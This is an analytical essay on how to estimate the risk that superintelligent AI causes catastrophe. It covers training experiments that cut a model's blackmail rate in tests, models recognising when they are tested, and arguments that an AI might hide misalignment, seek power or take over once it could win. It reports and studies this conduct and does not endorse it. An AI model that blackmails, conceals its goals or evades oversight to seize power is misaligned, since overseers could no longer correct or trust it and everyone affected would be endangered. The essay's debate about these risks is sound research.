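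A perfect score could mean that a model has learned to behave well in general or only that it has learned to pass the test. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used older Claude models to try to find out which kinds of training improve behaviour more generally. When they trained a model directly on cases like those in the test, it did better on the test but not in separate audits of its behaviour. They had more success with examples in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. In the test the AI itself faces the dilemma, so any improvement had to carry over from advising users to the AI's own actions.

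It did carry over, and Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* gives the size of the effect. Three million tokens of advice (a token is a word or part of a word) did as much good as 85 million tokens that imitated the test, about 28 times as much text. In another comparison, a model initially blackmailed people in 22% of cases. Training it on examples of good responses lowered the rate to 15%, while training it on the same responses with the ethical reasoning included lowered it to 3%. Kutasov and colleagues also found that it helped to train models on documents about Anthropic's constitution, its statement of how Claude should act and why, and on stories about AIs behaving well.

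In December 2026, another group at Anthropic, which studies what happens inside the company's models, was less encouraging. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the spring experiments, in which one kind of training improved little beyond the test score and another had broader effects.

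These results bear on the dispute because someone who expects doom on the grounds that training never reaches an AI's real goals should have been surprised by how far the advice carried over. Suppose, using invented figures, that this result had a probability of 0.5 under doom and 0.8 under safety. Someone who had put the probability of doom at 10% would lower it to about 6.5%. If the interpretability team's warning then had a probability of 0.7 under doom and 0.4 under safety, given the first result, she would raise her estimate to about 11%. This is not screening, because she learned something from each result, even though the two nearly cancelled out.

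But neither finding is about superintelligence. The advice experiment tested whether good behaviour carries over from one kind of situation to another when the model's ability stays roughly the same, while the dispute is about whether it carries over to a far more capable model, which may understand its situation better and have options no earlier model had. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, which rejects Yudkowsky's near-certainty, takes the core of his case to be that nobody can predict what AI will do once it has much more power than it had in training.

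More testing of the same kind gives a tighter estimate of how often a model misbehaves in situations like those in the test, but it doesn't show how the next model will behave when it can choose something the testers never thought of. If a model goes through 1,000 independent runs without blackmailing anyone, its true rate of blackmail in such situations is probably below 0.3%, since at that rate it would have had only a 5% chance of a clean record. Ten thousand clean runs would lower that limit to 0.03%.

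An engineer can safely extrapolate from ten trucks on a bridge to twenty because she knows how steel bends and roughly when it will break. Alignment researchers have test results from earlier models but no accepted theory of how behaviour changes from one model to the next. They can gain some confidence by predicting each new model's behaviour before they test it. A method that has correctly predicted five generations deserves more trust with the sixth than one fitted to the five afterwards, but that trust should be lower if the sixth differs from its predecessors in a new way, such as being able to overpower humans.

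### The test nobody can rehearse

People most want to know whether an AI that could take over the world, and knew it could, would refrain. Testers can try to answer this by faking the opportunity. They can put a model in a simulated company with lax security, let it believe nobody is watching, and see what it does.

A simulated opportunity to take over has to be convincing, and a more capable AI is harder to fool. S.K. believes that today's best models can probably already detect when people are testing them, and that future models are unlikely to be wrong about whether they could take over. If an AI recognises the simulation, its good behaviour shows only how it acts in simulations. Testers could avoid this problem by giving the AI a real opportunity, but then the test itself could lead to a takeover.

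Yudkowsky and Soares describe the difficulty as a gap between "before", when the AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people changing its goals, and "after", when it would succeed if it tried. Engineers can test their ideas only before the gap, but the ideas must work after it on the first try.

Barnett and colleagues question whether there is such a sharp line. They point out that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but could not conquer the world. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle range, where they can resist control in some circumstances but not others, and where people can watch for problems and fix them. Cars and aeroplanes became safer this way, and language models too have become much easier to control over successive versions.

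I find this a persuasive reason to expect warnings. An AI that can get away with a small theft before it can get away with a coup may well be caught stealing, and people could learn a lot from that. But even if AI improves gradually, there will be a first system, or group of systems, that could win, and everything engineers know about it will come from systems that could not. If the steps are small, the last system they tested will resemble this one in most respects, and they can reasonably rely on that resemblance unless the AI's behaviour depends on whether it can win. An AI that cooperates only because resistance would fail may behave just like one that values people until it can win, and then it will stop cooperating.

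S.K. answers the argument about gradual improvement with *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast in which a company improves its AI one version at a time. An intermediate version goes wrong without anyone noticing, because researchers cannot read its reasoning. The story is not evidence that this will happen, but it shows that gradual improvement depends on detecting problems, since people can fix only the ones they detect. Better ways of reading a model's reasoning would therefore make the record of earlier versions more useful as evidence.

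### Worry that people can see coming

Many people who are not worried now say they would be if AI became much more capable, or if more experts raised the alarm. Carlsmith wrote *Predictable updating about AI risk* soon after GPT-4 came out, when he saw that he and people around him had become much more frightened as AI improved, even though they had known it would. He argues that people who can predict they will become more worried should become at least somewhat more worried now.

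His example is about GPT-6, which OpenAI has since released. Someone thinks there is an 80% chance that it will be "scary smart". If it is, she will put the chance of doom at 50%, and if it is not, at 10%. Her estimate today should therefore be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. If she says 10% today because GPT-6 still seems remote and unreal, she is contradicting herself.

People can still predict which way their credence will move. Carlsmith imagines a person who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open a newspaper that will settle it. She can be 99% sure that her credence will rise, but she can't raise it in advance, because the 99% chance of a one-point rise is balanced by the 1% chance of a 99-point fall. The possible changes also balance for the woman waiting to see whether AI agents will hide their work. She gives the sign a 33% chance of appearing (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.3). If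 it appears, her credence rises to 18%, and if it does not, her credence falls to 6%. The average, weighted by those chances, is the 10% she has now.

The rule also limits how likely a big increase can be. Nobody should think there is more than a 50% chance that their credence will ever double, or more than a 10% chance that it will rise tenfold. If a person at 1% thought she had a 20% chance of reaching 10%, that possibility alone would add 2 percentage points to the average of her possible future credences, which is twice her current 1%. Carlsmith applies this to the philosopher David Thorstad, who once put the risk at one in five million. At that figure, Thorstad should think there is at most a 0.01% chance of ever seeing evidence that raises his estimate to 0.2%. Similarly, someone 99.99% sure of doom should think there is at most a 1% chance that her credence will ever fall to 99%.

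A sceptic can apply this to her own reasons for waiting. Suppose she puts the risk at 0.1% but would raise that to 5% if a leading scientific journal published a careful case for it. If she thinks there is a 10% chance of that happening within ten years, her estimate should already be at least 10% of 5%, or 0.5%, which is five times her stated figure.

Some people who think the danger is probably small can still expect to become more worried. Carlsmith describes a passenger in a boat on a river. She thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that a waterfall there would be big enough to kill her, so her risk of death is 8%. A mile down the river she will pass a sign if there is no waterfall, but she expects not to see one. If there is no sign, her risk rises to 10% and stays there until she can tell how big the waterfall is. Someone who thinks superintelligence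 is likely to arrive and likely to be safe is in a similar position if good evidence about its safety comes late. They should expect their worry to rise as superintelligence approaches, but only by about as much as the passenger's. If the passenger's estimate jumps to 50% when she sees no sign, either something else has surprised her or her original 8% was wrong.

All this assumes that the later judgement will be better than the present one, and sometimes it won't be. Carlsmith mentions people with a fear of flying, who know they will think a crash more likely once they are on the plane but have no reason to adopt that estimate beforehand. With AI, he is inclined to trust his later self, who will have seen more. But someone who thinks the public alarm of autumn 2026 was mostly social contagion could reasonably keep her estimate unchanged even if she expects more alarm.

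The rule creates a problem for anyone who accepts the screening argument but wants to wait for better evidence. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that superintelligence would end the world. If nothing she could learn before it exists can change that estimate, she should expect it to still be 10% on the day a company switches it on, so she already has the estimate she will have to use. If she thinks something could change it, she should be able to say what that is and by how much.

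Carlsmith does not want people to keep an old estimate just to be consistent. In 2021 he put the chance of doom by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that anyone would build the relevant kind of AI by then at 65%. Together these implied that if he saw such a system, he would think there was about a 92% chance of everything being all right. He realised that he would in fact be much more frightened than that, and soon more than doubled his estimate of the chance of doom. By his own rule, he should have thought in 2021 that such a large increase was less than 50% likely. He writes that the evidence in between may have justified the change, but that he may also have just been wrong, in which case it is best to say "oops".

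## Building a world-model and testing it before the event

Carlsmith had written out how he reached his 5%, so he and his readers could go back and look for the mistake, which they couldn't have done with a bare p(doom). A world-model contains mechanisms, which are claims about what causes what (training gives an AI its aims), and premises, which are the further facts the mechanisms need (companies will want to build such an AI). It usually also contains analogies, in place of experience that nobody has. The result can be a flat prediction, as in Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025); a percentage, as in Carlsmith's analysis; or a story with dates, as in the scenario *AI 2027*.

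### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Yudkowsky and Soares start from the way companies make AI. Engineers set up a network of billions of numbers and run a procedure that adjusts them until the system performs well, but nobody can read the numbers and say what the system will do. According to *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of their book, they think training that rewards success produces a system that acts as if it wants things, much as a chess program acts as if it wants to keep its queen. The system may want things its makers didn't intend. For example, evolution favoured people who survived and had children, and people came to crave ice cream. In their view, a superintelligence with equally unplanned wants would have little reason to keep humans around, and it would win any fight because it could think thousands of times faster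 than people, copy itself in minutes and use science nobody has discovered yet.

*Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the book's website, argues that we can predict some results of a much cleverer mind's actions without being able to predict the actions themselves. Its example is the chess program Stockfish 17. You can easily predict that Stockfish will beat you, even though you would have to play at least as well as it does to predict its moves.

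Some invented numbers show how much harder it can be to predict a chess game's moves than its winner. Suppose a spectator has a 30% chance of guessing each of Stockfish's moves correctly. Her chance of guessing all forty moves of a game is less than one in a hundred billion billion, yet she can be 99.9% sure who will win. Her confidence about the result comes from knowing how strong the players are, and her ignorance of the moves hardly affects it.

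The chess comparison depends heavily on assumptions about goals. According to the website, smarter AIs will reach "whatever destination they were steering toward". In chess that destination is known, because Stockfish's programmers gave it the aim of winning, and its win is the other player's loss. For AI, the comparison supports only the claim that a superintelligence would probably get what it wanted. Yudkowsky and Soares still have to show that it would pursue some goal consistently, that its makers could not have chosen the goal, and that people would not survive its being achieved. If a superintelligence wanted people to flourish, the comparison would support just as strongly the prediction that they would.

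It also assumes that skill decides the game. A strong club player would beat Stockfish if it started without its queen and both rooks, and even a perfect player can't beat a careful opponent at noughts and crosses. Kraus similarly objects that intelligence is not the same as power. A rogue AI might face well-guarded laboratories, other AI systems reading its messages, and billions of people with capable AI agents of their own. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people would not know how to keep those agents on their side, and that a superintelligence would need few experiments because it would learn more from existing data. Nobody knows how large a handicap a superintelligence would start with.

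### Six premises and a product

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) assigned probabilities to six claims about the world up to 2070, each on the assumption that the earlier ones were true. The claims concern AI that outperforms the best humans at tasks such as science, strategy or persuasion, makes plans, and understands how power over people would help it.

| Premise | Credence | Product so far |
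|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such AI | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| AI that won't seek power against its makers' wishes is much harder to build than AI that will but looks attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power this way, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
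| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

His arithmetic is right. He thought he should probably add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit the chain, such as one that starts with somebody building the AI out of scientific curiosity. In May 2022 he raised his total to more than 10%.

Small changes to the inputs can double the answer. If the first five figures go from 65, 80, 40, 65 and 40 to 74, 91, 46, 74 and 46, the product is 10%. Few people could justify choosing 46% over 40% for any of these claims, so a reader who accepts the whole chain still can't tell 5% from 10%. Carlsmith called the estimate "highly-unstable". The chain does help readers identify which claim they disagree about. Someone who is now 95% sure that such AI will be possible by 2070 can replace the 65% and get 7.5%, without reconsidering how hard alignment is.

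### Do long chains make the risk look small?

Nate Soares thinks Carlsmith's figure is far too low and partly blames the form of the argument. In his *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares calls the mistake the multi-stage fallacy. People hesitate to give any claim a very high probability, so each extra step lowers the product. Someone who has no idea about any of the steps and gives each one 50% gets 12.5% from three steps and 1.6% from six.

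People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have already come true. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, each of three premises has a 90% chance of being true, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Each premise alone has a 50% chance, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. But the premises tend to be true or false together, so the chance that all three are true is 36.5%. To reach that figure by multiplying conditional probabilities, a forecaster would have to give 50% for the first premise, 82% for the second if the first is true, and 89% for the third if both are. Most people would give a much lower number for the third.

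Soares adds that survival is the outcome that needs several things to go right. If three things must go right and each has a 50% chance, humanity has a 12.5% chance of surviving and an 87.5% chance of doom. The person who knew nothing about the steps can therefore put the chance of doom at either 12.5% or 87.5%, depending on which outcome she breaks into parts.

Carlsmith anticipated some of this. An appendix to his report restates the argument twice, once with fewer premises and once with survival as the conclusion, and he tried to keep his probabilities consistent across the versions. He points out that a short chain can hide steps that still have to happen. Some outcomes do require many things to happen, such as winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. He also doubts that survival requires everything on Soares's list, since even researchers who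 aren't very competent might solve the alignment problem if it is easy. When one underlying fact makes several premises true together, he would make that fact a separate premise, so in the example above he would first ask whether alignment is hard.

The length of the chain doesn't explain most of their disagreement. Soares gave 85%, 95% and 95% for a three-step version, which multiply to 77%. Carlsmith's six figures, folded into roughly the same three steps, are 65%, 32% and 25%, which multiply to about 5%. Soares's answer is still fifteen times Carlsmith's. Timing accounts for a factor of 1.3, the difficulty of alignment for a factor of 3, and whether misaligned AI would end in catastrophe for a factor of almost 4. Soares can still say that Carlsmith made the short version agree with the long one, so the long chain may have lowered both estimates. But the last two factors deserve most of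 the attention of anyone choosing between 5% and 77%.

### *AI 2027* after twenty months

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) tells the story of a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI gradually takes over AI research and then improves itself into a superintelligence. The story has one ending in which the company races ahead and humanity loses control, and another in which the company slows down and things go better.

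A story with twenty independent details, each 80% likely, has about a 1% chance of being right in every one. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, accepts this. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he says the aim was to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. The writers thought 2027 was the single most likely year, but their median dates were later. It would therefore be unfair to reject the scenario for one wrong detail, or for the date alone. Better tests are whether the model predicts anything that its rivals do not, whether it fits what has happened so far, which premise the result depends on, and whether the conclusion would survive a different analogy.

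*AI 2027* did risk being wrong about the speed of AI progress. Forecasters at FutureSearch, who studied the writers' models before publication and built their own versions, expected AI to take longer to match the best programmers because of research bottlenecks, companies' commercial incentives and government intervention. The scenario seemed far-fetched to them, but a year later many of its specific predictions looked "scarily close". Progress has been slower than in the scenario, but Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that it was faster than most other forecasters expected. Superforecasters and the general public were furthest off.

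It made no such prediction about doom. Its two endings start from roughly the same premises, so even if every prediction up to the point where they split came true, that would not be evidence for the bad ending over the good one.

The AI Futures Project has graded its AI 2027 scenario twice. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The top score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, was predicted to climb from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 but reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted rise. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. The leading American companies were at most two months apart, whereas the scenario predicted that the fictional company OpenBrain would be three to nine months ahead.

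The missed benchmark prediction gives little reason to prefer rival forecasters. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey of outside forecasters. The AI Futures Project reports that they too were over-optimistic about SWE-bench, expecting a score of 88% by the end of 2025 when the actual figure was 81%. Their forecast for AI companies' revenues was only about half the actual figure.

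Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from August, puts the pace at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 65%, because they had dropped some old predictions from the count, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. They judge that the scenario got early 2026 right, when coding automation took off, and mid-2026 largely wrong. It predicted that China's government would have merged the country's AI projects by then, which apparently has not happened. Their largest error was about how prominent AI would be in the public's mind, at least as measured by the survey they had chosen. Readers who distrust the writers' assessment of their own predictions can consult the *AI 2027 Tracker*, whose maintainer has no connection with them and lists evidence for and against each prediction.

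These misses fit a pattern. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, an older forecast by Kokotajlo. Its technical predictions mostly came true, including that chatbots would write notes to themselves and then become agents, but most of its political and cultural ones did not. The two endings of *AI 2027* depend on whether people decide to slow down. This record justifies some trust in the scenario's predictions about what AI will be able to do, but much less in its predictions about how companies and governments will respond.

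The scenario's dates depend on the premise that AI will soon do AI research. To estimate when, the original model used METR's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI can complete with a given reliability. A graph the writers first shared contained an error. Real progress on coding tasks was 0.66 times as fast as the graph predicted, but 1.04 times as fast as a typical run of the model predicted. The writers also realized that nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to replace human programmers. The original model's median date for a superhuman coder was December 2028. Lifland distrusted it enough to give 2030 as his own estimate, and by August 2026 he thought his estimate looked better.

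The newer method uses "uplift", which is how many times faster AI makes programmers' work. The AI Futures Project reports that, in Kokotajlo's median estimates, uplift is 2 today and would be 20 when a leading company would sooner fire its programmers than give up AI coding. The part above 1 doubles every five months, so growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. But METR's study of programmers measured an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low. If the true figure today is 1.2, the part above 1 has to grow from 0.2 to 19, and the date is a year later.

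Forecasts based on time horizons, uplift and revenue produce similar dates, which gives Kokotajlo some confidence in them. But the same people chose the inputs, which weakens the agreement as evidence. The writers admit that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views, and Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his own figures. Their dates also moved later during 2025, and then Kokotajlo's median for replacing programmers moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

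The dates in *AI 2027* assume that AI research is mainly skilled thinking, which speeds up as the thinkers do. Research could also be compared to a factory line, where the slowest machine sets the pace. If coding takes half of a research team's time and AI makes it 20 times as fast, the whole project goes only about 1.9 times as fast while the other half stays the same. *AI 2027* partly accepts this. It predicts that doubling coding speed would speed up AI research by much less, because researchers would still have to wait for computing power. Halstead also allows for unknown steps that would rule out the quickest takeoffs. If research is more like a factory line, superintelligence would arrive later and more gradually, but that would not make it safe. The dates therefore depend on the analogy much more than the danger does.

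### What a formal model would need

Physicists can use equations to test an argument about a rocket without launching it. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) examines what a mathematical model would need before it could do the same for the hypothesis that almost any goal, if an AI pursued it to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. The paper calls this the weak version of Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, after the economist's rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It takes no position on whether the hypothesis is true.

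A rocket example illustrates their method. Bob says that Alice's rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves. A model in which the Moon stands still cannot test his argument, however accurate it is in other ways. Likewise, a model can test a step in the argument for extinction only if it includes the feature that step depends on.

| Step in the argument | What the model must include | Something that fails |
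|---|---|---|
| People cannot fully specify what they value | Humans, happiness and harm must not be basic, ready-made parts of the model | A game with two moves, "help" and "harm" |
| An AI with the wrong goal has reason to take its surroundings apart | The AI must be able to change or dismantle almost anything | A virtual conference hall full of inert furniture |
| Extreme disruption kills everyone | Some outcome must stand for human extinction | A boat-racing game where the worst result is a crash |
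| A powerful enough AI gets round any restriction | At least one way round, such as persuading others, copying itself, breaking the restriction or using something its designers did not know about | A model of the Earth built in *Minecraft* |

The model must also be an honest attempt to describe reality. Finally, to prove anything with it, a team of outstanding experts must be able to work out a near-optimal strategy for each goal and rigorously show that it is one. The real world meets every condition except this last one, which some kinds of poker do meet.

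These demands conflict. Mathematicians solved a form of poker because its rules give a fixed list of things a player can do. No such list exists for an AI that can dismantle nearly anything, including the devices meant to restrain it. A researcher can create one by assuming that the restraints cannot break, but then she has assumed the answer to the question she wanted to test. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that a suitable model might be extremely complicated, though they do not prove it impossible, and that testing by experiment might mean building the dangerous system. Present scientific methods might therefore be unable to show whether the risk of extinction by AI is real. They leave open the possibility that researchers could split the problem into smaller ones and solve them separately.

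Proofs already exist about one of the smaller problems. In simple model worlds, an ideal planner with a randomly chosen goal will usually prefer to keep many options open, which looks like seeking power. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* examines how far such theorems bear on existential risk and, as its title suggests, is skeptical. As the table shows, a world simple enough for the proof can barely represent people, let alone their extinction, and training does not pick an AI's goals at random.

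### Simplifications that are "true enough"

Even without a formal model, people can do more to check an informal argument than ask whether it sounds convincing. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) sketched how to do this for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, using methods that engineers developed for safety cases. In their reading, the book's argument requires four claims to all be true: that present techniques can reach superintelligence, that the result will not be aligned with human survival, that it will overpower human control, and that the first lethal failure will be the last.

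They then looked at how each claim is tied to evidence, which they call tethering. Scores from successive generations of models support the first claim fairly directly. The second has some experimental support. In the video game CoinRun, an AI learned to reach a coin that always lay at the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the AI often ran to the end anyway. Barrett and colleagues note that this happened in narrow systems and that experts dispute whether it carries over to language models. The later claim that a superintelligence would overpower everyone rests mostly on theory and analogy.

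They also searched for "felicitous falsehoods", a term from the philosopher Catherine Elgin for simplifications that are false but true enough for the purpose. A physicist who ignores friction is using one, and she can work out roughly how wrong it makes her. Four simplifications in the book passed:

- AI becomes more capable with more computing power and data. This has been true enough so far, but may not stay true all the way to superintelligence.
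- Nobody can inspect or list all the goals an AI has learned.
- Reinforcement learning, which rewards an AI for success, gives it the goal of seeking power.
- A powerful misaligned AI hides its misalignment until it is confident of winning.

The last two verdicts are generous. A designer of safeguards is wise to assume that the AI seeks power and hides it, but a forecaster who does the same has assumed most of her conclusion. Carlsmith examined the power-seeking step at length and gave only 40% to his premise that AI that avoids unintended power-seeking would be much harder to build than AI that seeks power but still looks attractive to deploy. Barrett and colleagues do say that "true enough" depends on the decision at hand, and they suspect that nobody could answer every serious objection to the book.

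The second claim, about alignment, also leans on the comparison with evolution. Kraus points out that no engineer was watching evolution, ready to pause it, try out awkward cases and change course. Dog breeding is closer in that respect, and breeders have produced animals that are mostly friendly, though some bite. If training is like evolution, unplanned wants look almost certain. If it is like breeding, they become a matter of degree, and the book's near-certainty does not survive the change. (Breeders never had to deal with a dog cleverer than they were, so their success is not much comfort either.)

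Kraus thinks the case for doom depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would win, and what happens before anyone builds a superhuman one. We now have a partial answer to the last question. In the book's story, the makers of an AI called Sable do no real safety testing, and when it attacks computer networks, intelligence agencies blame human hackers. In reality, METR investigated the July break-in by OpenAI's agents and published its findings in August. The story's error doesn't refute the book's argument, but it supports Kraus's complaint that Yudkowsky and Soares expect society to carry on without noticing the danger.

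Barrett and colleagues conclude that when a system is unlike anything before it, people can only examine the reasoning behind a prediction, because they have no experience against which to check the prediction or the argument for it. Regulators who license a new kind of power station can also compare it with earlier stations and a mature theory, even before it is built. Barrett and colleagues therefore suggest that developers could take smaller steps, so that each new system is similar enough to the last for experience to be useful evidence.

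### Popper and tomorrow's knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper thought he could prove that some forecasts are impossible. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history. Nobody can predict future discoveries by scientific methods, he reasoned, because anyone who could predict a discovery in full would already have made it. He concluded that nobody can predict history to the extent that it depends on new knowledge.

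That leaves room for some forecasts about superintelligence. If it didn't, optimists and pessimists would both have to stop making them. An engineer in 1890 could not have described a working aeroplane in every detail without inventing it, but she could have predicted that heavy machines would fly one day, since birds do, and that a country with such machines could attack cities far behind an army's lines. Neither prediction required her to know how the wings would work. Popper himself allowed predictions of what will happen under stated conditions.

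The chess comparison holds for the same reason. Nobody can predict which weapon a superintelligence would invent, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't need to, so long as they are right about its goals and its advantages. But Popper's argument counts against anyone who gives much weight to a detailed scenario, such as Sable's pandemic followed by microscopic factories.

Leaving out what people will learn about alignment is harder. The book does so with a conditional claim that everyone dies if somebody builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and "anything remotely like the present understanding of AI". This holds human knowledge fixed, so Popper's objection does not apply. But the companies are still learning, so predicting that people will in fact die also requires predicting that researchers won't learn enough in time. An optimist who says they will is making the same kind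 of prediction.

Forecasters can try to get around this by extrapolating how fast knowledge grows without saying what it will contain, as *AI 2027* does with uplift. Popper also warned that a trend is not a law, and that one that has lasted for centuries can end within a decade if the conditions behind it change. Extrapolators have done better than doubters since the spring of 2025, so the conditions behind progress in capabilities have evidently held so far. Alignment has no comparable trend to extrapolate, because there is no agreed way to measure how much of the problem remains.

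Carlsmith's 40% estimate for his third premise depends partly on what he expects researchers to learn by 2070. He observed that fifty years is a long time to make progress. Nobody can support that expectation by fully describing the missing method, because anyone who could do so would already have solved the problem.

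## Allowing for the chance that the model is wrong

Carlsmith's 5% and Soares's 77% each come from multiplying the probabilities of several premises, and each is only as good as the argument connecting those premises. If the argument contains a mistake, the right figure could be very different. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) shows how to include this model uncertainty in an estimate. The paper is about scientific reports in which a disaster is judged almost impossible, but the same arithmetic works for an argument that a disaster is almost certain.

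### The correction in both directions

Suppose a safety report puts the chance that an experiment will cause a catastrophe at one in a billion. Now imagine 100,000 equally convincing reports, each on a different experiment, and suppose that one in every thousand, or 100 in all, has a serious hidden flaw. If each experiment with a flawed report has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, those 100 experiments will cause one catastrophe on average. The other 99,900 will cause about 0.0001. A reader who can't tell which reports are flawed should therefore put the risk from any one experiment at about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the reported figure.

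A catastrophe can happen either when the argument is sound or when it is not, so the general rule adds the two chances:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if it is not) × P(not sound)

For the safety report this is 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001, or about 0.00001. Almost all of it comes from the second product, so the reader's answer would still be about 0.00001 if the physicists had calculated one in a trillion. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives a real example. Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist at the European laboratory CERN, spoke of a probability below 10<sup>-40</sup> that its largest particle collider would cause a black-hole disaster. The chance that a physicist has made a mistake is so much larger than 10<sup>-40</sup> that a listener learns almost nothing about the risk from the figure.

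The reader's answer depends instead on the chance that the report is flawed and the chance of catastrophe if it is, and nobody calculated either. If one report in a hundred is flawed, her estimate of the risk rises tenfold. If the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is only one in 100,000, her estimate falls to about one in 90 million. Ord and colleagues chose one in a thousand for both chances in their own example and got one in a million.

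A reader might see an argument that the chance of doom is 99% and think the argument has a 50% chance of being sound. If it is unsound, everything else she knows about AI suggests a 5% chance of doom. Her overall estimate is then 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5, or 52%. The table shows how this estimate changes as her 50% and 5% guesses vary.

| Chance that the 99% argument is sound | Fallback of 0.1% | Fallback of 5% | Fallback of 50% |
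|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19.9% | 23.8% | 59.8% |
| 50% | 49.6% | 52.0% | 74.5% |
| 90% | 89.1% | 89.6% | 94.1% |

Model uncertainty lowers a very high estimate, but only so far. Someone who gives the argument for a 99% risk an even chance of being sound can't go below 49.5%, even if she is sure that humanity is safe otherwise. To reach 0.1%, she would have to give the argument about a one in a thousand chance of being sound. A sceptic who finds the case for doom "interesting but unproven" and puts the risk at 0.1% is therefore making a much stronger claim, that the case is almost certainly unsound.

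The correction can raise or lower middling estimates. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that Carlsmith's six-premise argument has the wrong structure. His 5% estimate becomes 9.5% if her fallback estimate is 20%, and 3.8% if it is 1%.

Ord and colleagues respond to the objection that doubt about an argument could lower the risk as easily as raise it. That is true in general, but when the estimate is one in a billion, almost any alternative is higher. Another objection is that their reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They reply that without any plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel. They also apply the correction to their own paper. If there is only a 10% chance that they are right to raise an estimate from one in a billion to one in a million,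 the reader should still put the risk at about one in ten million.

### How careful arguments go wrong

Retraction rates in science give some idea of how often arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 of their papers if readers checked every journal as closely as the leading ones. That is a lower limit for the rate of serious error, because many wrong papers are never retracted.

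"Probing the Improbable" divides the ways a scientific argument can fail into errors of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin had the wrong theory when he worked out from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity helps keep the planet warm. A model fails when scientists apply a good theory to a simplified picture that leaves out something important. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because of a calculation error: one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

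An argument is sound only if its theory, model and arithmetic are all correct. Someone who is 80% confident in a theory of how AI systems acquire goals, 70% confident in the model she built from it and 99% confident in her arithmetic should give the argument about a 55% chance of being sound. Nobody has retraction rates for arguments about superintelligence, so the first two figures are best guesses.

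### Igniting the atmosphere

Before anyone had exploded an atomic bomb, physicists on the Manhattan Project asked whether one could start a fusion reaction that would spread through the atmosphere. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, as saying it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run that risk.

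The best-known calculation is LA-602, a Los Alamos report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote in August 1946, a year after the first test. They compared the energy that reacting nitrogen nuclei would add to very hot air with the energy the air would radiate away. Where they had no measurements, they exaggerated the danger, for example by assuming that nuclei react whenever they collide. The air still lost energy faster than it gained it. At the highest temperatures the margin shrank to a factor of about two, but no bomb then under consideration could have heated enough air to those temperatures.

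They ended less confidently, saying that a "distant probability" remained that the air could burn in some more complicated way. They wanted more work done because their argument was complex and had little experimental support. In terms of the formula, they had shown that the risk was practically zero if their argument was sound, but admitted that they couldn't say what the risk was if it wasn't. In 1945, Teller had told Enrico Fermi that the risk was greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because for the first test they had relied on "longer extrapolations from known facts".

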